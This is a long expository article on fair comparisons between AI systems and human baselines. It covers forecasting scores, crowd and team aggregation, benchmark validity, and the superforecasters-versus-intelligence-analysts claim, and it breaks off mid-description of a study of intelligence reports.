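# Comparing AI systems with human experts, teams and institutions: what a fair benchmark requires

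## What it means to compare an AI system with people

Researchers often judge an AI system by giving it tasks that people also do and comparing the results. The tasks usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score means little alone, since ten per cent may be a poor result or an excellent one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide that nine countries and the European Union drew up for outside evaluators, recommends interpreting scores against a validated measure of human performance or a similar reference point.

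Two forecasting results from 2026 can be summarised as "AI beats human forecasters" and "human forecasters still beat AI". These summaries seem to conflict mostly because they leave out who was compared, how, and on which questions. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In a separate Metaculus contest for the summer of 2026, a team of ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus selects and pays on the basis of their track records, finished slightly ahead of a team of ten bots, though not by a statistically significant margin, as Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) on 1 December. The cup ranked entrants individually, and the people among them were not necessarily the world's best.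 The contest between Pros and bots compared each team's combined forecasts, on its own list of questions.

### The two sides

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the tasks that the AI system faces, used as the standard of comparison. The comparator is whoever produced that performance, such as a crowd worker, a chess champion, a panel of ten professionals or a whole organisation. A report that lists only "Human performance: 87" gives a baseline without identifying the comparator. The word "superhuman" has no fixed meaning unless the writer specifies both the comparator and the tasks.

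Comparing an AI system with a group is more complicated because groups produce results in different ways. Ten forecasters can each write down a probability without speaking to one another, and their answers can be combined into one forecast, usually by taking the median or the average. An institution such as a weather centre or an engineering firm produces its result through divided labour, shared data, review and rules. Averaging the guesses of a weather centre's staff about tomorrow's weather would not reproduce the centre's forecast.

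The boundary of an AI system is also less clear than it looks. A language model by itself turns text into text. Developers wrap it in a scaffold (also called a harness), software that gives the model searches, tools, memory, repeated attempts or several cooperating copies. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking one such system, from the company FutureSearch, for the chance that colds would become half as common by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent.

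An evaluator can test a model alone or the whole system, including the model's harness. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system, because developers often don't disclose its inner workings and the model's score alone would not represent how the product performs in use. They concede that the same model then looks more or less intelligent depending on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Either choice is defensible, but readers need to know which one the evaluator tested, because a model may not outperform people on its own even if the system does.

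### The Brier score

Forecasting makes a convenient test case because the world eventually supplies the answers, and because a simple measure of error exists. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

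The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating exactly what they believe. If the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second depends only on the event, and is 0.25 for a toss-up but 0.0475 for an event with a 95 per cent chance. A perfect forecaster of toss-ups therefore has an expected score of 0.25, while someone who says 0.7 for every event with a 95 per cent chance has an expected score of 0.11, which is better despite the worse judgement. Readers cannot judge skill from a Brier score without knowing which questions it covers.

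Luck also affects forecasting scores. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and one forecaster says 0.8 while a rival says 0.6. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the first forecaster averages 0.16 and the rival 0.20. But one time in five the event doesn't happen, and then the rival wins, 0.36 to 0.64. It takes many questions to tell the two apart reliably, and the closer they are in skill, the more questions it takes.

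### What a comparison has to settle

Any claim that an AI system matches or beats people needs six details: who represented humans, which tasks they did, what information each side had, how much time and money each could spend, who judged the results, and how certain the verdict is. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, combines several of these in one item: which humans took part, under which conditions, and what the evaluators did to make the human and machine conditions comparable.

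Which people an AI system should be compared with depends on the purpose of the comparison. Burnell and colleagues want to place AI systems within the whole range of human cognition, so they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report the percentage of that sample that a system outperforms. This baseline would be of little use to a ministry considering replacing its analysts, which would want to see the analysts' own scores.

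The difficulty with tasks is knowing what a score is evidence for. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the broader ability it is meant to measure. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes a case where this went wrong. Researchers had found that OpenAI's GPT-3 came close to or surpassed human accuracy on four tests of analogy, including letter puzzles (if abc changes to abd, what should happen to pqrs?). The keynote speaker and Martha Lewis then reordered the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, while GPT-3 and its successors did substantially worse. Those models are long out of date and newer ones may handle the changes well, but the problem was partly the test,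 because researchers could not use the original items alone to distinguish general skill at analogy from familiarity with the ordinary alphabet.

Information can also reach one side by a route that nobody intended. This is called leakage. The same essay describes the best-known case, that of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. An official study in 1904 accepted his abilities as genuine, but in 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. A language model has much the same advantage when its training data contain a benchmark's answers, or when it "forecasts" an event it has already read about.

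Burnell and colleagues ask for the same instructions, response format and access to tools on both sides, but identical conditions can handicap one side. In ARC, a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids, evaluators gave the models of 2025 each grid as an array of digits, because the models did much worse with pictures. A person who had to work from the digits would presumably struggle. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that scoring should always be the same, but that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on whether the evaluator wants a controlled contrast or each model's best performance. Its advice concerns comparisons between models, but evaluators face the same choice with people. They can measure how people do under the machine's conditions or when working as they normally would, and the two results may differ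 greatly.

According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters, people who have shown top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Limiting both to the smaller budget would leave the superforecasters almost no time to think. Letting each side spend what it usually spends is a fair test of a different question, which is whose service produces the better forecast, and the results should then include cost alongside accuracy.

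Judging is easiest when an outcome settles who was right, provided the question was clear enough. No outcome settles the quality of a design document or a research report, so human experts or another model must grade it, and either may favour one side's style of writing. Judges can also miss a difference between people and models if they mark only the final answers. The keynote speaker's group gave people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, a simpler version of the ARC puzzles and asked for the underlying rule as well as the finished grid. When their grid was right, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time and the models about 70 per cent.

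Both the AI system and the people add uncertainty to the result. A model may answer the same question differently on a second run, and a second sample of people would have scored differently from the first. An evaluator who wants to claim parity, meaning performance close enough to the comparator's to count as equal, has to set the margin in advance, because a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two contestants. The Pros did not establish a clear lead in the summer contest, but that does not by itself show that the bots performed as well as they did.

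### From one champion to paid crowds

For a long time, AI systems were compared with a single famous player. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, Kasparov was the obvious person to compare it with because he was the world champion, and the rules of chess left little to judge. Reading and reasoning in ordinary language have no world champion, so the makers of language benchmarks turned to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured such workers on GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks on which the best system's score had risen from 70.0 at the suite's launch to 83.9. The workers averaged 87.1 and led on six of the nine tasks. Nangia and Bowman rightly called this a conservative estimate of human performance, because the workers were non-experts who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples.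 A system that scored above 87.1 would have outperformed beginners, but not necessarily experts.

*SuperGLUE* (2019), a harder successor to GLUE, trained its workers on up to 30 examples per task, paid them $23.75 an hour on average, and took the majority vote of five workers on each item. This vote is an odd measure of human performance because it can be more accurate than any of the voters. Suppose that each worker answers 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and that their errors are independent. The majority of five will then be right about 94 per cent of the time, so a system that scored 90 per cent would beat every worker and still fall short of the "human" baseline. Real workers make some of the same errors, so the gain from voting is smaller, but the baseline still measures the combined answers of five people who did not confer.

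*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) judged these human baselines unreliable. For six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, the human score was based on 100 random test items each. At an accuracy of 90 per cent, chance alone can move a score on 100 items by about six points in either direction, which is more than the margin by which new systems take first place on many leaderboards. Average pay also varied considerably across the suite, down to $3.60 an hour in one case, and nobody knows how much effort people made at that rate.

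### Checking the baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) later carried out a broader audit in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They drew on measurement theory, the body of work on what makes a test sound, and on the AI evaluation literature to recommend how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. They condensed these recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly, although claims of "super-human" performance often depend on such measurements. This conclusion rests on their own checklist, and reviewers with laxer standards would reach a milder one, but the data are public,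 so others can reassess the same baselines.

Poor documentation may be the easier problem to fix. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites Wei and colleagues on developers who announce that a model scores "above human average" without defining the level of expertise behind the average. The standard requires developers who use a human baseline to describe the sample and how the evaluators recruited it, give statistics on the people's performance, describe any differences between the people's test and the model's, and explain how the evaluators elicited the people's performance. Developers without a human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison.

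McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. SuperGLUE, for example, reported how the people behind its human baseline were paid and trained, and that their answers were combined by vote. The baseline was still weak, but critics could identify its weaknesses four years later because the procedure had been published.

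## Choosing the comparator: average person, expert, best individual, team or institution

The makers of early language benchmarks rarely decided which people a system had to beat. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* traces how SuperGLUE's human scores were produced and shows that the human comparator varied by task. On a task about word meanings, the human score was the average of individual annotators' scores, 80 per cent. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it was the accuracy of a majority vote among five paid workers, 93.6 per cent. Three of the five best systems at the time beat the majority vote on the sentence task, but none reached the individual average on the word task. Despite the different comparators, the leaderboard listed humans as a single entry, in eighth place.

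The reading test SQuAD used different human comparators in its two versions. For the first, the researchers took one worker's answer to each question and scored it against the other workers' answers. For the second, they used a majority vote. The best systems beat people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. The second version also added questions with no answer, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the stronger comparator. One critique recommends publishing every annotator's answers so that readers can work out the best and worst human scores.

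Most published claims use one of six comparators, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to beat: the average person, the typical professional, the best individual, the combined answers of many people, the working team and the institution. The order can change with the task. A majority vote can improve human answers on a language benchmark, but chess beginners who voted on their moves would probably still lose to a grandmaster.

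### The average person

Comparing a system with the average person shows whether it outperforms most people. Burnell and colleagues would make this comparison separately for ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They expect a system that scores above their sample's median on all ten to do well in many real-world settings. If it scores below the median on any faculty, they expect it to struggle in at least some settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

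The average person is an informative comparator for abilities that nearly every adult uses, but a program that reads X-rays better than the median adult might still be useless in a hospital.

The average also depends on who takes the test. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that "human level" has no stable meaning when evaluators test whoever is easy to reach, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. The choice of questions matters too, because a system can exceed the human average on an academic benchmark and fall short of it on more realistic tasks.

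### A common scale for people and machines

Romero and colleagues propose replacing benchmark averages with a set of scales for different abilities, all tied to the population of the whole world. The level of a question depends on the share p of the world's people who would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p)

If the scale's base, B, is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Readers could then see from a system's level on each scale how rare its ability is among people, whichever benchmark supplied the questions.

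To build the scales, Romero and colleagues collected questions with published human success rates from five sources, including PISA (an international assessment of 15-year-olds), TIMSS (which tests younger schoolchildren in mathematics and science) and ICAR (a free set of reasoning tests). A language model then rated each question on 18 kinds of demand, using written rubrics with levels from 0 to 5. Language models also estimated how the world's population would do. For example, 19 per cent of the PISA students had solved a problem about walking speed, and the model had to adjust that figure for age, schooling, health, forgetting and other differences between the students and everyone else.

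Under the rubrics, each step up any scale should cut the success rate about tenfold, but the estimated factors differed widely: about 32 for volume (how long a task takes), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Five steps up the spatial scale would therefore make success about three times rarer, while five steps up the volume scale would make it more than 30 million times rarer. Without a correction, a system at level 4 on both scales would wrongly appear equally strong on both. The corrections are rough because some rest on few questions, and on the social cognition scale the estimated success rate rose with level instead of falling.

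The results depend on the language models' estimates. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues checked the models on a smaller version of the problem. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked for the success rate of everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, the five models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

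The models' estimates did not help on TIMSS, where the subgroups were countries. The unadjusted national success rates had a correlation of 0.83 with the overall rates, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models' estimates. Two of the five models reduced the average error, but by less than one percentage point. The models did much better for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia (a correlation of about 0.59) than for one that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia (about 0.02). Romero and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the method gets predictably worse as cultural distance grows. This is a serious defect in a scale that is supposed to represent everyone. The good result on ICAR offers limited reassurance, because about three-quarters of the people in that test's original sample lived in the United States.

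Romero and colleagues point out that the world's population also includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so a "human level" set by all of humanity may be easier to reach than one set by healthy, educated adults. They answer that the population only fixes the unit, much as the size of the Earth once fixed the metre, and that evaluators can then place any group of people on the scale. This is reasonable, but evaluators must still choose the comparator. The scales also can't measure work that only groups can do. No one person can turn the world's raw weather observations into a global forecast by hand, so p is zero for that task and its level is infinite.

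### The typical professional

For an employer or customer who might replace a person with a system, the relevant comparator is a typical member of the profession, working on problems within their specialism. For its human baseline, *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences, recruited a separate group of people, 74.4 per cent of whom held doctorates. It matched each person's expertise to the subfield of the questions, so that a biologist would not lose points for knowing little physics. Each person answered the questions twice, the second time with background information, as the models did. A laboratory that wanted such a prediction would probably ask someone with similar expertise, although holding a doctorate does not make someone practised at forecasting experiments.

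Professionals also need enough time and a reason to try. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how much time and what resources people had and, for full credit, how the evaluators motivated them. They warn that failing to elicit people's best performance can make the human baseline artificially low, leading developers to overstate a model's risk. In a product announcement, the same weak baseline would exaggerate how well the product compares with professionals.

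There is a strong case for using the ordinary professional as the standard, because that is who most users would otherwise rely on. A patient sees the doctor on duty, and a small firm hires the translator it can afford. If a system does better than the typical professional at the same price, these users gain by switching, even if the best doctor or translator in the country would beat it. A rule that AI systems must first outperform the leaders of a field would deny users that gain, even though most of them could never buy those leaders' services.

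This standard is weak because an average can hide rare, serious mistakes. Two suppliers can have the same average quality even if one occasionally fails in a way that no competent professional would. Users who care about such failures need to know the distribution of errors as well as the average.

### The best individual

Comparison with the best individual shows whether any person can still do better. IBM used this standard for Deep Blue and later for Watson, which played the quiz champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at *Jeopardy!*. In fields without such a champion, evaluators often use the best person in their own sample, whose level depends on the sample's size. If skill follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 people is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

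Suppose an AI system scores two standard deviations above the human mean, which puts it ahead of about 98 per cent of people. It would outperform everyone in a random sample of 10 people about 79 per cent of the time, but everyone in a sample of 100 only about 10 per cent of the time. "Better than every person we tested" can therefore be true of a system in a small study and false of the same system in a large one. A percentile avoids this problem because it does not systematically rise as the sample grows. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the top human score in their sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

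Luck inflates the top score as well. If half the variation in test scores comes from luck, the top scorer of ten will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on that test but only about 0.8 above it on a repeat. Organisers who select people or bots by their past results face the same problem. To compare a system with the best person rather than the luckiest, evaluators should use one set of questions to identify that person and another to run the comparison.

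*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose and interpret machine-learning experiments, uses the best human result on each task as its expert baseline. It recruited 24 specialists who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two specialists attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant.

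Using the better of two specialists' attempts as the baseline sets a higher bar than "expert baseline" suggests. If two specialists attempt a task, a third specialist of the same ability has a one-in-three chance of producing the best of the three attempts. An AI system equal to the typical specialist would therefore fall short of the baseline on about two tasks in three. This baseline suits someone who wants to know whether a system exceeds good human work, but falling short of it does not show that the system is worse than most experts.

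### The combined answers of many people

Combining many people's answers usually removes some of their errors, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. How much it removes depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose each of n forecasters makes errors that average zero with variance s², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², divided by n². This simplifies to:

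error variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With s² = 1, r = 0.3 and n = 10, the group's error variance is 0.37. An AI system with an error variance of 0.5 would clearly beat the typical member, whose error variance is 1, and lose to the group. The same experiment could produce reports of both "AI beats human forecasters" and "human forecasters beat AI".

| Number of forecasters averaged | Error variance if r = 0.3 | Error variance if r = 0.6 |
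|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the system beats the average of three people's estimates but loses to the average of four. With a correlation of 0.6, it beats a crowd of any size, because adding people never brings the average's error variance below 0.6. Recruiting people who think differently can therefore improve a human baseline more than recruiting more people. Averaging also doesn't remove shared bias, so if everyone overestimates a probability by ten points, the average will too.

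Everyday terms easily blur the distinction between individuals and groups. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, use "superforecaster-level" to mean either the top level of human expert forecasters or the collective level of a group of them, which can be quite different thresholds. Lee and colleagues also reason that the best models of 2024 had probably overtaken the average individual by a wide margin, because they roughly matched the median forecast of the general public. The arithmetic of averaging supports that inference, but a direct comparison with individuals would be better evidence.

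Some people consider it unfair to compare one model with a group. ForecastBench compares single models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced an update to the benchmark, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a crowd's median is typically more accurate than any particular member. The reader asked for one model to be compared with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

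The objection is right if the aim is to learn whether a model forecasts better than a person. But someone who already pays for a panel's combined forecast needs to know whether the model can replace the panel, and for that purpose it is fair to compare one model with several people. Averaging many runs of the model may not close the gap, because runs of the same model tend to make similar mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average of ten runs of the system above would have an error variance of 0.41, still higher than the ten people's 0.37. At a correlation of 0.6, it would be 0.32, lower than the people's.

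### The working team

A team that talks may do better or worse than the average of the same people's separate forecasts. Suppose the ten forecasters discuss each question first. Each learns something, so their individual error variance falls from 1 to 0.6, but they also pick up one another's mistakes, so the correlation between their errors rises. If the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the error variance of their average forecast falls from 0.37 to 0.33. If it rises to 0.7, that variance increases to 0.44, and the average forecast is less accurate than before even though each member has improved.

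Many tasks require a team to produce a single design, plan or diagnosis, so there are no individual answers to average. Members can divide the work, supply knowledge that others lack and catch errors. But they can also lose time waiting to speak, defer to the most confident person or leave the effort to somebody else. Psychologists call the resulting drop in performance process loss.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, compared AI systems with human teams whose members worked together. They recruited 462 people through university mailing lists and a business school's participant pool, and formed 74 teams of three and 40 teams of six. Each team worked on three of six problems and had up to 12 minutes to agree on one creative idea for each. The problems ranged from plastic waste and staff turnover to an imaginary pandemic that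 spreads when people say "sorry". The participants were 28 years old on average, just over half were students, and they received £15 for about an hour.

The human teams produced 341 valid ideas. Teams of three or six AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and o3, produced 4,541 under 71 combinations of model, team size, discussion rules and other settings. GPT-4.1 then rewrote every idea in the same plain style so that the wording would not reveal its origin. Five trained human judges, who did not know where the ideas came from, rated each for novelty and usefulness. Hu and colleagues rescaled both ratings from 0 to 1 and multiplied them to get a creativity score. In their results, Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

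| Measure | AI teams | Human teams | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.297 | 0.151 | 1.50 |
| Novelty | 0.532 | 0.309 | 1.29 |
| Usefulness | 0.583 | 0.569 | 0.08 |

A d of 1.50 means that the average AI idea would score higher than about 93 per cent of the human ideas, if both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread. The advantage came almost entirely from novelty, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant.

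Hu and colleagues also report that the best AI idea scored 58 per cent higher than the best human idea, but this comparison favours the side with more attempts. If both sides had drawn their ideas from the same normal distribution, the best of the 4,541 AI ideas would lie about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of the 341 human ideas only about 2.9. The 95th percentiles avoid this problem and still favour the AI teams, 0.47 to 0.31. The results for the top ten ideas per problem are more mixed. AI teams supplied roughly nine in ten of the ideas, but only 80 per cent of the top ten for novelty and 75 per cent for usefulness. They took every top-ten place for creativity because their ideas more often scored well on both measures.

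Even working alone, AI agents scored far above the human teams in the experiment, averaging between 0.253 and 0.306 depending on the model. Teams of agents could do worse than one agent. When several copies of GPT-4.1 proposed ideas and picked the one they rated highest, without discussion, they averaged 0.212, compared with 0.253 for a single copy. When they instead repeatedly proposed new ideas and compared them with the existing ones, they averaged 0.308.

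Larger human teams did no better than smaller ones, with averages of 0.142 for six people and 0.155 for three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 462 participants worked in teams, so the experiment cannot show whether the human teams did better than one person would have alone. The AI teams were compared with small groups of mostly young adults who had 12 minutes and were paid a modest flat fee. The study did not compare the AI teams with a design firm that had experienced staff, several weeks and a client to satisfy, which would be much harder to beat.

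### The institution

Unlike a temporary team, an institution can collect data for years, keep records of its past mistakes and be held accountable for its failures. Even simple review can change whether an AI system outperforms the human comparator. Suppose a professional makes a serious error in 5 per cent of reports and the firm's reviewers catch four out of five of these errors. Serious errors then remain in 1 per cent of the reports the firm sends out. An AI system that makes serious errors in 2 per cent of reports would do better than the professional alone but have twice the firm's error rate.

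The best institution is the right standard when a society already relies on it and failure would do great harm. People planning an evacuation depend on the forecast a weather centre issues, and replacing the centre with a system known only to outperform the average meteorologist could make them less safe. Using the best institution rather than an average one makes sense because a government can often use the best available forecast, whereas a patient can rarely choose the best doctor.

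This standard can also be too strict. Many people have no access to a first-rate institution, and a system that falls short of one may still be a great improvement on what they have. Institutions can be slow and expensive, so a slightly worse answer that arrives in time may be more useful.

The choice between the professional and the institution should depend on what the AI system would replace. If the firm in the example used the system to write reports and kept its reviewers, the professional would be the right comparator, but evaluators would also have to test how well the reviewers caught the system's mistakes. If they still caught four out of five, serious errors would fall from 1 per cent of reports to 0.4 per cent. If the system's errors were harder to spot and the reviewers caught only half, the rate would stay at 1 per cent, even though the system made fewer than half as many errors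 as the staff.

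## Turning an institution's work into answers that can be scored

Evaluators can use an institution as a human baseline only if they can score what it produces. A weather centre's forecast of tomorrow's temperature in degrees is easy to score. An intelligence agency is more likely to write that a country "will be more at risk of widespread internal violence in the next year". This example, from *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), was invented to resemble real reports. It gives no probability and does not define "widespread". It could also be true if the year passed peacefully, because a risk can rise without the event happening.

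Intelligence reports also have purposes besides accuracy. Their readers want to know why events might happen and what would change the outlook, and analysts choose their questions with those readers in mind. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser write that the US agencies have not systematically assessed the accuracy of their own estimates, and argue that they could and should. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found that many people in the agencies resist scientific measurement of accuracy and prefer that critical reviewers evaluate analyses.

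An evaluator who wants a score anyway can extract probabilities from the institution's texts or ask its staff to answer a benchmark's questions. Extraction keeps the institution's own questions and the benefit of its internal review, but someone has to decide what probability the wording implies. Asking the staff produces clear numbers, but the result reflects a group of employees more than the institution, because they are answering questions they did not choose, in a format they rarely use, and usually without the review that a report goes through.

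Extraction can also leave out much of the work. For *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports but could convert only 2,013 into numbers, from verbal probabilities such as "likely". These were very well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. They were also underconfident, or closer to 50 per cent than they should have been. The score excludes the other 44 per cent of the forecasts, so it overstates the agency's skill if analysts use their vaguest language for their hardest judgements.

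### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts

People often say that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who have access to secrets by about 30 per cent. The claim matters for AI because people may infer from it, without a direct comparison, that a system that matches superforecasters must also beat the intelligence agencies. The evidence for the claim comes from the second route, asking the staff.

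In 2010 the US intelligence agencies launched an internal prediction market on their classified network. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) explain in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that participants traded options on events using points instead of money. An option priced at 60 per cent of its payout implied a 60 per cent chance of the event. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ran out in 2020.

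From 2010 to 2015 IARPA, the agencies' research funder, also ran a forecasting competition for outside teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It asked volunteers for probabilities directly, trained them, put some in teams and gave more weight to those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

The 30 per cent figure appeared in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that its top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. People now usually support the claim with a later study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues, which covered 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of the company Good Judgment, point out that fewer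 than a fifth of those questions had closed when the column appeared, though they do not know what Ignatius had seen.

Goldstein and colleagues compared the internal market with the project's most accurate method of combining forecasts. The market had an average Brier score of 0.23. The project's method averaged 0.15, which is 34.7 per cent lower when calculated from the unrounded scores.

The popular claim misdescribes both sides of this comparison. The project's forecast drew on both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. Some of the confusion came from people connected with the project. A 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues described Goldstein's result as a victory for superforecasters, and Good Judgment acknowledges that imprecise wording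 on its website added to the misunderstanding. A project member quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* was more careful, saying that the project as a whole had beaten the agencies' market by "25 or 30 percent".

The traders in the market were employees who had chosen to take part, and they were not necessarily experts on the questions. A reader of Leech and Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, observed that a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a break from work.

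### How much the method of combining forecasts explains

The project's winning method was called All Surveys Logit. It took recent forecasts from selected people and weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results. It then "extremised" the combined forecast, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. A common formula for this is:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, a combined forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.84. This adjustment makes sense when each person has different evidence. If ten people each say 0.7 for a separate reason, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has alone. If they all rely on the same news story, extremising makes the combined forecast too extreme.

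Leech and Yagudin argue that the difference in method explains part of the 34.7 per cent gap. Their best evidence is that, in the same study, the prediction market used by the project's volunteers did about as well as the agencies' market, and the volunteers' average forecast did notably worse. Whether the project beat the agencies therefore depended on how it combined its forecasts. Nobody applied All Surveys Logit to the analysts' forecasts, so the study can't show how much of the gap would have remained if both sides had used it.

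*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that the advantage of elite crowds over less skilled ones was substantially larger than the difference between prediction markets and polls of forecasters, so selecting good forecasters may matter more than whether they trade or state probabilities. But All Surveys Logit did more than replace a market with a poll. It also weighted people by skill and extremised the result, and the agencies could have done the same with their own staff.

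Goldstein and colleagues also chose All Surveys Logit after seeing the results, because it was the most accurate of the project's methods on these questions. Choosing a method this way usually exaggerates its advantage, but probably only slightly here, because several of the project's other methods came within 2 per cent of its accuracy.

The scoring rule may have helped the project too. It averaged each forecaster's daily scores over the time a question was open. Suppose a question asks whether a coup will happen within two days. If the coup happens on the first day, the question closes and that day's forecast determines the whole score; otherwise it determines only half. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected scores by giving a higher probability on the first day than they believe. Leech and Yagudin note that the project rewarded its poll forecasters under this rule, while both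 prediction markets used a different one.

The two groups also differed in pay, motivation and access to information. One commenter pointed out that the project's forecasters received $150 gift cards for a year's work. Another suggested that analysts might trust secret information too much because it is secret. The study did not separate the effects of these differences.

Classified information evidently did not give the analysts' market a large advantage over the volunteers' market on these questions. But the questions had to be ones that people without security clearance could answer, so they were not a good sample of the problems for which governments collect secrets. An analyst who has read a general's messages might have a large advantage in forecasting an attack that no newspaper has mentioned.

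Even if an AI system clearly beats superforecasters, it therefore doesn't follow that it beats intelligence agencies. The market on which that inference relies also played only a small part in the agencies' work. One person Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it during its entire existence.

### Reading probabilities into reports

Stastny and Lehner scored the reports by turning statements in them into forecasting questions. They selected 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, each reflecting the consensus of analysts from several agencies, and drew 99 questions from them. They wrote precise definitions for 71 of the questions. For example, "widespread violence" could become a clash that killed at least 100 people within a week. They kept the other 28 closer to the reports' wording. The internal market's administrators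 posted all 99 questions for traders to answer.

Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then supplied the missing probabilities. For each question, an analyst first gave a personal probability. After reading the report, the analyst gave the probability it implied, then the probability it implied in light of current events, and finally an updated personal probability. Most questions had only two or three readers because few people had permission to see the reports.

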